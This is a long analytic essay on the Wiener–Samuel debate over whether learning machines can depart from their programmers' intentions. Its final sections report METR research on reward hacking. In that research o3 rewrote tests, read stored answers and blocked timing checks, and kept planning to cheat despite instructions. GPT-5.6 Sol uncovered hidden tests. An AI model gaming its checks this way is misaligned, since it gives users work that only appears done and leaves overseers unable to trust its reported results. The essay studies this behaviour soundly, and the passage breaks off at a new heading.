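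Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that Dreyfus had cut the quotation short. In the next sentence, Wiener said that when the machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener was contrasting chess programs with the stronger checkers programs. Papert thought the whole matter unimportant because Wiener was not a leader in the field.

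Papert's correction makes Wiener look better on chess but worse on checkers. According to the passage Papert restored, people already recognised the play of checkers programs, up to the endgame, as better than a master's. This recognition was unjustified, since Samuel reported in 1967 that his program still could not outplay the masters. In *Science*, Wiener claimed only that a checkers machine could beat the person who programmed it, which was true. Dreyfus also judged the near future poorly. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert reports that one beat him while his paper was in press.

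These mistakes barely weaken the essay's argument. Wiener needed only one example of a machine that had learned a policy its maker did not foresee, and Samuel had built one. But a reader who believed what Wiener wrote about chess would have thought such machines were more capable than they were, and therefore that the danger was closer.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener argues that people may need longer to understand a machine than the machine needs to finish its work. He sets no limit on how much longer, and it could be years or generations. Within a limited range, machines act much faster and more precisely than people, so they can surpass people at a task without being more intelligent. Sound criticism of what a machine did may therefore come long after it could have made a difference. To prevent disasters, Wiener says, people's understanding of their machines should develop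 *pari passu* (at the same pace) with the machines' performance.

Wiener illustrates this with a driver who cannot stop his car before it hits a wall. The example doesn't quite fit, because the driver knows what will happen and hits the wall because seeing and braking take time. It supports the weaker claim that slow reactions can make control useless, which is true even of very simple machines.

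Wiener gives a better reason later in the essay. When people automate the programming itself, he says, neither the designer nor the operator can properly follow many of the steps the machine takes towards a result, or tell which "tactical intentions" its operations really have. He doesn't explain what it means for an operation to have an intention. In 1954 he had used "purpose" for the result towards which a machine's feedback steers it. He may have meant no more than that here, but a reader may still ask whose intentions these are.

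Wiener worries especially about undesired consequences outside the strategy of the game. Samuel's checkers program could not cause any, since nothing that happens on a checkerboard matters elsewhere. A machine that ran a factory or a war would cause them constantly, and the people in charge would have to foresee them while it was still running.

### Correction needs information

Wiener argues that being able to switch a machine off is not enough, because human action works by feedback and someone has to know when to use the switch. He says that ataxia can be quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis. An operator whose machine handles data faster than he can follow is like a patient with ataxia who cannot sense his own position. He can turn the machine off but may not learn in time that he should.

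Wiener then turns to the sorcerer's apprentice. The boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and it is about to drown him when the master returns. Wiener says that if the boy had had to search his master's magic books for the charm to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy's problem differs somewhat from that of the patient with ataxia, because he can see the water rising and knows that something is wrong. He lacks the knowledge to stop the broom and the time to find it. Together, the two cases show that a person who wants to correct a machine must learn in time both that it is going wrong and how to put it right.

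The bottle factory is the most realistic of these cases. Its owner has programmed it for maximum productivity, and an enormous stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes *m* bottles a day, *s* of them sell, and the owner finds out after *d* days, the unsold stock is

(*m* − *s*) × *d*

Suppose, for illustration, that the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000. After 180 days the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles. If he had found out in half the time, he would have had half as many. So even a machine running at an ordinary speed, like this factory, can do damage before its owner responds if his sales reports are slow.

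### How the purpose goes wrong

In these cases Wiener is mainly concerned with delay. His example of a war machine raises the other danger, a purpose that is wrong from the start. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war, and that machines that could not learn were probably already in use. A learning machine needs experience, but by the time there had been enough nuclear wars to train it, humanity would probably be wiped out. Weapons also change so quickly that the early wars would no longer be relevant. The designers would therefore have to train it on war games, as the military already trained its commanders. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

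This example supports the last step, the need for the right purpose, and shows how an intelligent person could get the purpose wrong. The designers of the war machine are neither careless nor greedy. They train it on a score because they have nothing better, and if the score leaves out even one thing the country cares about, the machine can sacrifice that thing.

Wiener retells the story of the monkey's paw, which he had used in 1949 and 1954, with a few more details. The father now wishes for £200, the company admits no responsibility for the son's death, and the paw's first owner has used his third wish to ask for death. One could add that the father still has two wishes left when he hears the news, so he has a way to correct his mistake. They don't help him, because the paw grants his corrections as literally as it granted the first wish and brings the son back as a ghost.

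Wiener presents all these tales as stories about literal-minded magic, but the genie in the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him and does not misunderstand anyone's wish. Wiener had been more careful six years earlier in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he used the genie for machines that learn and the paw for machines that cannot. In 1960 he drops this distinction and draws one lesson from both tales, that whenever two agencies foreign to each other work together for a common purpose and communication about this purpose is incomplete, the results will be unsatisfactory. This lesson fits the father and the paw but not the fisherman and the genie, who had no common purpose.

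The essay also expresses a nearly opposite fear. In 1947 Wiener had compared machines to slaves because they would drive down the wages of anyone who competed with them. He now finds a contradiction in slavery itself. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help, and subservient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. Wiener thinks clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. As machines operate at a higher level, he writes, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer.

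Wiener places the passage about the Greek slave directly after the war machine, but it supports the first step of his argument and has no bearing on whether anyone chose the right purpose. It is meant to show that something can serve people without remaining subject to them. The weak point of the analogy is that a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and a machine may have none. Another reading avoids this difficulty. A master who depends on a cleverer adviser cannot check the advice, and will end up doing what the adviser thinks best even if the adviser is entirely loyal. On this reading the slave supports the step about understanding, because the master can still give orders but no longer knows which orders to give.

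The literal-minded machine and the clever slave are dangerous for different reasons. The bottle factory ruins its owner because it follows his order exactly, and a factory with enough judgement to ignore the order would have saved him. Wiener doesn't say how people could get a machine that departs from its instructions only when it should.

### The conditional

The essay's best-known sentence comes straight after the remark about incomplete communication. Wiener considers the case where people use a machine to achieve their purposes and "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it is over. In that case, he writes, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

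Wiener's warning applies to people who start machines they cannot correct. They can stay safe either by making sure that the machine's purpose is the one they want or by making sure that they can interfere. It follows that anyone who is not quite sure of the purpose should not start a machine they cannot stop. This version of the warning may be more useful, because Wiener offers no method for becoming quite sure, and the story of the monkey's paw suggests that it is very hard.

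Without its first half, the sentence means that people should be quite sure of the purpose they put into any machine. That is a much stronger demand, and it is unreasonable for most machines, because people often find out what they want from a machine by seeing it do something else. If Samuel had given piece advantage the wrong sign, he would have watched the program throw away its pieces and then changed the sign. The shortened sentence also leaves out any hint that faster information or a slower machine would help, although most of Wiener's examples are about this.

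There is one good argument for the short version. People may think they can interfere and discover their mistake only when they try, like the apprentice with his broom. If nobody can tell in advance whether the condition holds, a careful person will assume that it does. But this is a reason to be cautious about the condition, and someone who has read only the second half of the sentence does not know the condition exists.

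Wiener's examples differ in which half of the sentence they illustrate.

| Example | Was the purpose wrong? | Why was correction too late or impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Car and wall | No | The driver reacts too slowly |
| Patient with ataxia | No | He gets no information about his position |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Only in having no stopping point | The boy does not know the charm |
| Bottle factory | Yes, output replaced profit | The owner learns the facts six months late |
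| War machine | Yes, points replaced the national interest | Nobody can take back a nuclear war |
| Monkey's paw | Yes, the wish left out the son | The son dies before the father hears of it |
| Clever slave | No | The master depends on the slave's judgement |

The bottle factory shows most clearly how the two halves of the argument work together. The owner goes bankrupt because the factory was programmed with the wrong purpose and he saw the sales figures too late. If he had programmed it for profit and supplied the figures, it would have stopped by itself. If he had seen the figures in time, he would have stopped it after losing a few days' worth of bottles.

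Of Wiener's examples, only the war machine both learns and does harm in the world. The factory, the broom and the paw do not learn, and the checkers program harms nobody. *Science* printed a line under the essay's title warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener had a real machine with unforeseen strategies and good reasons for thinking that speed is dangerous. But in 1960 he had no real machine that combined the two, so he relied on a prediction about war.

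### The slower time scale of science

A learning machine is dangerous largely because it works so much faster than people, but in the last part of the essay, "Time Scales", Wiener says the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is slower. People are the faster partner when they take part in political history or the development of science. He writes that fifty years in the life of science are like a day in the life of a person.

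Wiener describes science as a long process of control and communication through which people come to understand and control matter. An individual scientist sees only a small part of this process. He may believe that his work serves human ends he cares about, but he must constantly check this belief against results, most of which arrive after his death. Like the factory owner, he is short of information, but in his case the delay comes from the slowness of science.

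Wiener cannot give scientists the advice he gave to users of fast machines, because nobody can be quite sure what a discovery will eventually do. He asks them instead to use their whole imagination to look ahead in history and work out where new powers may lead, though he admits that this is difficult and can succeed only in part. He accepts the scientists' view that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denies that it justifies "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better.

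This part of the essay most closely reflects Wiener's own conduct, since he had refused military work after the war based on just such a guess about consequences. It also offers the least practical advice. Wiener writes throughout about the individual scientist, but the difficulty he describes is that one life is too short to see the results. An organization that outlives its members could keep checking for longer than any of them, and Wiener was lecturing to a committee of such an organization.

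## Samuel's reply: a machine has only its programmer's intentions

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960 with a two-page piece that he called a refutation. He defended the popular belief, which Wiener had attacked, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener's best evidence against this belief was a program that Samuel had written and that had learned to beat him. The two men agreed about what the program had done but disagreed about whether its learned policy was ultimately Samuel's.

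Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints the core of Samuel's reply as four sentences with four omissions. Freethink includes the words left out at the first omission, "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel's tone is dismissive, but the four sentences make a fairly complete argument.

### No genie and no will

Samuel first rejects Wiener's fairy tales. He writes that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and "does not possess a will". The genie in the bottle has a grudge before the fisherman meets him, so picturing a computer as a genie already assumes the point in dispute, that a machine can have intentions of its own.

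The best support for this premise is the checkers program itself. Samuel wrote the rules for its search, its scores and the formula that set its weights. Together, these three fully explain any move the program made, without attributing any wants to the machine.

Samuel's premise is more interesting if it rests on tracing each move back to a rule than if it rests on the definition of "machine". *Can Machines Think*, a philosophical article, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which contrasts a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". By that definition a machine cannot have a will. But this settles only what to call a learning computer, and Wiener could have answered that it may not be a machine in the dictionary's sense.

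### What "put in" means

The second premise is that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel must mean that whatever comes out follows from what went in, not that somebody wrote down every result beforehand, because nobody gave the checkers program the weights it ended up with. A clerk who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on a desk calculator does not know the product in advance, but he doesn't think the calculator made it up. On Samuel's view, the learned weights are likewise the result of a much longer calculation. This reading also explains the one exception he allows, an infrequent malfunction, since a faulty part can produce a result that does not follow from the input.

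However, Samuel did not supply all of the program's input. The input also included the opponent's moves and the moves the program made against itself, which Samuel did not choose. He supplied the rules by which the program turned these moves into weights. So the premise shows that the machine added nothing of its own, but a further argument is needed to show that the result belongs to the programmer.

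### Subsidiary intentions

Samuel argues that the "intentions" a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from these by rules the programmer laid down.

Suppose a shopkeeper tells his assistant to reorder any item when fewer than twenty are left, and the assistant orders nails. The shopkeeper had not thought about nails that day and might be surprised by the bill, but the order is still his, because it came from his rule and his aim of keeping the shop stocked. The same goes for the weight the program learned to give mobility. Samuel had not intended mobility in particular to count for so much, but he had intended the program to play well and had given it a method for finding out which features mattered.

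This answers Wiener's evidence neatly. Wiener pointed to policies that the maker did not foresee. Samuel can agree that he did not foresee them, because he claims only to be their author.

By Samuel's definition, a programmer's intentions are those "as specified," which may differ from what the programmer had in mind. Had Samuel set the program to play give-away checkers by mistake, losing would have counted as his intention. Similarly, the father's wish in the story of the monkey's paw is entirely his own, so Samuel could accept the story as a description of computers without giving up his definition.

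### Rules for changing the rules

In his third sentence, Samuel writes that the machine "will not and cannot do any of these things" until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. The version that Today in Science History prints has a cut just before this sentence, so the list of "these things" is missing. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article on artificial intelligence research, reports Samuel making almost the same statement with the list included. Samuel says there that programs will tell machines to modify their own rules, to modify the way they modify them, and so on. Programs will also tell one machine how to program another, and even how to design and build a second, more powerful one.

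Samuel therefore expected nearly everything that Wiener expected. Wiener thought that each new level of policy took a machine further from its maker's control. Samuel replied that the number of levels makes no difference, because the first instruction always comes from a person. His checkers program already had one rule for adjusting its weights and another for replacing useless features. If a later version could also revise the replacement rule, it would need another rule for when and how to do so, and a person would have written that one.

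This is probably the strongest part of the reply. A critic has to say at which level the intention stops being the programmer's, and any choice looks arbitrary. The checkers program had two or three levels, and nobody was tempted to say that the intention at the third belonged to the machine.

The last sentence explains why Samuel found the opposite view absurd. If every step in a machine's working follows from its instructions, he sees only two ways it could still develop a will. Either the will comes from nowhere, which would be magic, or following instructions is enough to produce one. In the second case the human will could be the same sort of thing, and Samuel concludes that it would then be an illusion and man's actions "as mechanical as the machine's".

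Some of his colleagues accepted the second answer. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that man is no more and no less determinate than the computer. They said his genes program him at birth, and his talents and other traits depend on how he absorbs and uses what life gives him. This does not necessarily make the will an illusion, since many philosophers hold that a choice can be real even if laws determine it. Samuel's dilemma is persuasive only to readers who already believe that human choice is more than mechanism.

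### What Samuel conceded

Samuel accepted that machines could outdo people. He told Burck that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a man years. He said it used no information or technique that people could not know, and he expected the same to be true of a future championship chess program. He also expected machines that learn from experience to be common in relatively few years, and thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees.

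In the passages of the reply that Today in Science History prints, Samuel does not explicitly say that a machine's output can be more useful than its input, but his results imply it. He put in a list of features, and a policy that beat him came out. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is a claim about where the output came from, so the output can still be much more useful than anything that went in.

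Samuel also thought people would stay ahead of machines, for a reason not given in the 1960 sentences. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence, or at least more "understanding", than the machine is to simulate. The qualification is necessary because Samuel played checkers worse than his program, so he can hardly have needed a better grasp of the game to write it. His advantage was in understanding how to make a program learn. If every advance in machines needs an advance of this kind in people, then man, "as the great originator", will necessarily be on top, in Burck's words.

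Wiener said that people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance. Samuel thought it would have to, because nobody could build a machine without first understanding how to instruct it.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Several researchers were then building devices whose connections strengthened automatically after a successful response. One of these, the Perceptron, built by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, improved with practice at recognising numbers and letters. The builder of such a machine might not need to know how it does what it does, in which case Samuel's claim that a machine has only its programmer's intentions would no longer hold. In 1959 Samuel had thought that this approach, which he called the neural-net approach, should lead to general-purpose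 learning machines but was much less efficient than designing a highly organised network to learn specific things.

Samuel dismissed the exception as a practical matter. Too little was known about the brain's connections to build a reasonable copy, and he put the chance of doing so at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck adds that others had estimated the cost of duplicating all the brain's cells and connections, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, at more than $1 quintillion, or 10<sup>18</sup> dollars. His own figures for the brain do not give anything like this. He credits it with 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections for each:

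10<sup>10</sup> × $0.05 + 10<sup>10</sup> × 100 × $0.01 ≈ $10.5 billion

The larger sum is about right only if every cell connects to every other one. By the same article's figures, the cost argument was therefore off by a factor of about a hundred million. This correction does not affect Samuel's own argument, that people did not understand the brain's wiring. But that argument assumes that such a machine would have to be a copy of the brain to be a worry.

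### Lovelace and Turing

Samuel was defending an old position. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Samuel's sentence about instruction is very close to hers. But Lovelace was describing a machine that would follow instructions on punched cards, while Samuel had to defend the same view for a machine that learned, and he added the idea of subsidiary intentions.

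Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, replied to Lovelace's remark, among other objections, in a 1950 paper in the journal *Mind*. The paper is now best known for its imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Bernardo Gonçalves, who studies the paper's origins, draws on an anecdote told by Turing's friend Robin Gandy and reads the paper as part of an argument with philosophers, mathematicians and scientists about what digital computers could do.

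Turing first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark does not rule out a machine that learns, since she only lacked evidence that machines could. He then considered the stronger objection that a machine can never do anything really new, and replied that nobody can be certain his own original work did not simply grow from what others had taught him. Samuel could have accepted the first answer, but the second would have bothered him because it treats people and machines alike.

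A third version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", mostly because he was careless in calculating what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a machine, a person or a book. In Burck's account, Newell and Simon later made surprise the test of creativity, defining creation as producing "effective surprise" in others and in the creator. Burck objects that any computer can do something trivial or incomprehensible that nobody has done before, and that the hard part is producing something competent judges would value.

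Turing thought the whole objection rested on a mistake. People assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences, so they see no merit in working them out. Samuel did not make this mistake, because working out consequences was the whole merit of the machine he had built. But a reader of his reply might easily make it, by concluding from "nothing comes out which has not been put in" that nothing new or surprising can come out.

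At the end of the paper Turing proposed to write a program resembling a child's mind and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. This raised the question of how a machine can change its rules by learning if those rules completely describe how it will behave. Turing answered that the basic rules stay fixed, and that learning alters only less ambitious rules that hold for a while. The checkers program works this way, with its fixed formula and changing weights, and Samuel makes the same point about the chain of instructions. Turing added that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though he may still predict some of its behaviour. Wiener made the same point ten years later, with alarm. So a person can hold both that every rule goes back to the programmer and that the programmer does not know what his machine is doing.

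Turing differed from Samuel mainly in his view of people. He compared the mind to an onion whose layers are the parts we can explain mechanically, and left open the possibility that stripping them all off would leave nothing in the middle. Samuel rejected the argument because it led to that possibility.

### "Neither a myth nor a threat"

Two years after the reply, Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in a social science journal, that AI "is neither a myth nor a threat to man". He described it as a serious attempt to find machine methods for problems that ought "in all justice" to go to machines but still seemed to need human intelligence. Some researchers wanted a complete understanding of intellectual processes such as search, planning and induction, while others studied the behaviour of random nets in the hope of duplicating what the brain does.

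Samuel also concluded that AI promised to reduce technological unemployment. Wiener had been predicting the opposite since 1947. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (February 1964) whether the machines of the future would take away a lot more jobs, he answered, "They will." In their dispute about intentions, Samuel had relied on his knowledge of his own program, which he understood better than anyone, but he was no more of an expert on jobs than Wiener was.

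By then the newspapers had already taken sides. Freethink reproduces a clipping about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a page from 1960 headed "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Reporters also presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Both headlines are about machines turning evil or taking over, which suited Samuel, because he could truthfully say that his machine had no will of its own. But Wiener's war machine, which wins on points while the country perishes, has no wish to take over anything. The coverage lost that example, and a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought the question was whether computers had evil intentions. IBM sold computers and had its own reasons to prefer that question.

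### The drafts of 1981

Samuel returned to Wiener at the age of 79, in his comments for Masani's edition of Wiener's collected works. His files at Stanford contain two versions, saved on 3 and 4 March 1981. Both discuss Wiener's untroubled 1953 paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, and mention the 1960 essay only for contrast. In the covering letter, Samuel told Masani that he had found it very difficult "to differ with Professor Wiener as much as I do" and still write a satisfactory review.

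Samuel's harshest judgement appears in both versions. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener in his later years developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". As proof, Samuel cited the computer's large positive contribution to progress. This is weak evidence against the 1960 essay, because Wiener had not denied that computers would be useful. He had warned about machines that people could not correct in time, and a good record from machines that people could correct does not bear on that warning.

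Samuel made small changes overnight. On 3 March he wrote that Wiener had been complacent in the early 1950s partly because he believed that the computer would always be far inferior to the brain. He also accused Wiener of having treated difficult tasks as impossible. On 4 March he dropped that accusation and added that computers had become more complex and their inferiority less marked, "but the conclusion is still valid". He meant Wiener's conclusion that the dangers come from human stupidity, which Wiener had based on the crudeness of the machines. Samuel could drop that reason and keep the conclusion because his own 1960 argument had never depended on crude machines.

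The file of 4 March also holds some looser working text, below the command that ends the letter. In it, Samuel wrote that people who follow Wiener's point of view do science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also conceded more to Wiener than he did in the finished-looking version. He wrote that the automatic factory was slowly coming and that Wiener's assessment of its effect on society was "still valid". He thought computers would already be displacing many more office workers than factory hands if the growing economy did not have an insatiable demand for data processing. This fits poorly with his confidence in 1962, since it makes the jobs depend on demand continuing to grow.

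Samuel may not have published any of this in the same form. The printed volume has a single set of his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and four other papers, and a separate comment on the 1960 essay, so the text must at least have been reorganized between Stanford and the printer. The drafts are good evidence of what he thought in March 1981, but not of what he was willing to publish.

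The charge about man's failings is also unfair to Wiener, who blamed people too. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He said there was definitely that danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". If man turned out not to be smarter than the machine, he said, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." Samuel thought people had less to fear from computers once they saw that the failings were their own. Wiener saw no comfort in that, because lazy people would go on using the machines.

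## Can a learning machine depart from its programmer's intentions?

Wiener thought that a learning machine could depart from its programmer's intentions, and Samuel thought that it could not. Both can be right, because "intention" can mean any of three things:

- what the programmer wanted to happen
- what the programmer wrote into the machine
- what follows from what the programmer wrote, whether or not he foresaw it

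Suppose a library manager wants to free shelf space by getting rid of books nobody uses. She instructs a sorting machine to discard every book that no reader has borrowed in five years. The machine throws out the dictionaries and atlases, because the library doesn't lend them. Samuel could correctly point out that the machine added nothing to her instructions, even though she never intended to lose those books.

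Samuel's sentence about intentions, as Today in Science History prints it, uses all three meanings. "The intentions of the human programmer" seems to mean what he wants, "as specified in advance" narrows it to what he has written, and the "subsidiary intentions" are consequences of what he has written. A reader may accept the sentence because it is plainly true of consequences, and then wrongly conclude that a machine can only do what its programmer wanted, even though programs with bugs do things their programmers did not want.

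As a claim about what follows from a machine's program and inputs, Samuel's premise is hard to fault, even for today's systems. Nobody chose a large language model's billions of weights one by one, but they follow from the training program, the training data and the random numbers that started the process, much as the checkers weights followed from Samuel's formula and the games. The premise holds up because it rules out so little, so it is as true of a machine that bankrupts its owner as of one that makes him rich.

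Wiener worried about the difference between what people want and what they write. His contrast between the purpose "put into the machine" and the one "which we really desire" does not assume that the machine has a will, and neither does his example of the bottle factory that ruins its owner. So when Samuel showed that a machine has no will of its own, he refuted a claim that most of Wiener's argument did not need.

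Wiener was partly to blame for this. He opened his essay by attacking the belief that Samuel defended, and his genie and his Greek slave both have wills. If he had opened with the bottle factory, Samuel would have had much less to refute.

### Better programming as the cure

Samuel could have given a better answer by saying that a gap between what people want and what they write is their own mistake, and that the cure is to write better instructions. He came close to this in his 1981 drafts, where he blamed people's failings and not the computer. On this view, the library manager should solve the problem with the dictionaries by adding an exception for books that the library doesn't lend, which is the way most software improves.

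The fix works only if somebody notices that the result is wrong, finds the instruction that caused it, and knows what to write instead. Samuel did all of this with his own program, but he had a lot of help.

The checkers program's goal differed from winning because no computer could search to the end of a game. Samuel knowingly used substitutes for winning, such as a lead in pieces, and a more skilled programmer would have had to do the same.

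Samuel discovered only by experiment how these stand-ins failed. The program gave credit to positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier positions in which quiet moves had prepared for it. Samuel had it compare ratings over a longer stretch of play, but warned that it might then give credit to positions that came too early. He also saw a weakness in his rule for promoting the learning player, Alpha. Alpha could gain an early advantage in a game and still win after its scoring function got worse, and its opponent, Beta, would then adopt the worse function. In later tests, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its function.

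After 28 games, the program still had not learned how to win with two kings against one when the lone king held a double corner, even though it was well ahead on pieces. Samuel also made an ordinary programming error that disabled the promotion rule during part of the second series of tests, so the program he was running then was not the one he thought he had written.

Learning could also bring the program closer to what Samuel wanted. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program identified many features that had started with the wrong sign, which had made it count advantages as drawbacks. Departing from those starting values was an improvement. Samuel wanted the program to escape his own poor guesses about checkers, so Wiener's phrase about machines escaping their makers' control need not describe harm.

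Samuel's repairs mostly worked. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12 in the first series, then won 18, lost four and drew six in the first 28 games of the second. Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, partly because of the programming error, and that he had not played enough games to prove the learning stable.

Samuel could make these repairs because he had ways of judging the program that did not depend on its own score. People could play against it, and it could follow recorded games and measure how well its preferred moves agreed with those that checkers masters had judged best. He chose checkers partly because it had a body of knowledge against which to test the learning, and because it was familiar enough for many people to understand what the program did. He also wanted definite rules, and remarked that many economically important problems lack them.

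So the checkers program supports Samuel's remedy in a case where anyone can see who has won. A company that trains a machine to write good software or give good advice has no such final result to check against. Its engineers have to write a substitute measure of "good", and they will usually need another substitute to check the first.

### Reward hacking

Engineers now train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries various actions, a program or a person scores the results, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Samuel used an early, related method. Because such training responds only to the score, it also strengthens any high-scoring behaviour that the designers did not want, and researchers call the result reward hacking.

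In a well-known early case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, argues in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the agent lacked the general knowledge to recognise the objects in the game, let alone to understand that people meant it to race. On this account the agent, like Wiener's broom, had no means of doing better. The report then describes something different in newer systems.

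METR gave language models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. It had first tested the tasks on people to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult. The models sometimes cheated anyway, by changing the tests or finding a stored copy of the answer that the scoring program used for checking. When METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 wrote code that fetched the answer the scoring program had already worked out and kept the scoring program from measuring the true running time. The code got the right result and seemed to finish almost instantly.

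How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. METR found cheating more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or in about three runs in ten. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rates differ because a model working on RE-Bench can read the whole scoring function, which makes it easier to get round and may also prompt the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

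These figures are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by examining suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records of each run, and people checked whatever either method flagged. On a set of runs by an older model, the two methods together found five cases. Both methods found two of them, only the reviewing model found another two, and only the check of high scores found the fifth.

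METR also tested whether o3 could tell that it was acting against the user's wishes. After o3 had planned the cheat in the speed task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating matched what the user wanted, so its grasp of people's intentions was good but uneven.

Plain instructions hardly helped. METR took another task on which o3 often cheated and added a sentence to the request, such as one telling the model not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way. It ran each version 20 times, and in most runs o3's first response still contained a plan to cheat. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR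 adds that the story about the scientists was contrived and o3 could have seen through it, so the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

People did much better on the same tasks. METR paid its human testers more for higher scores and knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. This comparison makes people look a little better than they should, since they have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing so.

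A literal-minded machine in Wiener's sense would at least have followed the words of the request. o3 went against both the words and their meaning, since METR's request included an instruction not to cheat. It pursued a high score instead, although the score could not benefit it because METR's tests do not train the model. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried the habit over. Its behavior in a programming contest task supports this, since it often assumed that someone had left the answers within reach and wrote code to read them, although there were none.

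Samuel's formula attributes the result to "the human programmer", and in his case the same person wrote the checkers program and wanted something from it. With o3, OpenAI's engineers wrote the training program, other people wrote the tasks and the text from which it learned, and METR wrote the request. These contributions pulled in different directions. METR instructed o3 not to cheat, but o3's training overrode this instruction, and the person using the machine had the least influence.

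### A measurement that depends on the question

A year later the problem had grown serious enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its trial submissions to uncover tests that the task was supposed to hide. The estimate depended on how METR treated such runs.

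| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what METR considers reliable |

The largest figure is at least 23 times the smallest because the scoring programs METR wrote accepted solutions it did not want. According to those programs, GPT-5.6 Sol did most of what METR asked of it on some very long tasks, but it failed them by METR's own idea of solving a task. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

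METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text, and it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. It also cautions that the wording of a task and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the record rate does not by itself show that newer models are generally less honest.

None of this refutes Samuel's premise, since everything o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did followed from their training and the requests they received. METR also supports his cure, recommending that developers who catch a model cheating repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model. Punishment teaches the model to avoid getting caught, which it can do by cheating more subtly. METR reports that OpenAI saw this happen when it trained a model not to exploit a task and the model then cheated in ways that were harder to detect.

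But a developer can repair only the faults somebody notices. METR found that people can easily recognise cheating when a model describes its plan, but that otherwise they may need to know the subject and read the code closely. Some cases were unclear even to METR. In one task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

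Developers also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, since customers do not want software that only appears to work. METR found cheating in models from several companies in 2025, and at a record rate in an OpenAI model in 2026. Samuel may be right that better programming would fix it, but so far good programmers with a strong motive have not done so. His answer amounts to a prediction, based on his checkers program, about what programmers will eventually achieve.

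### A purpose that nobody put in

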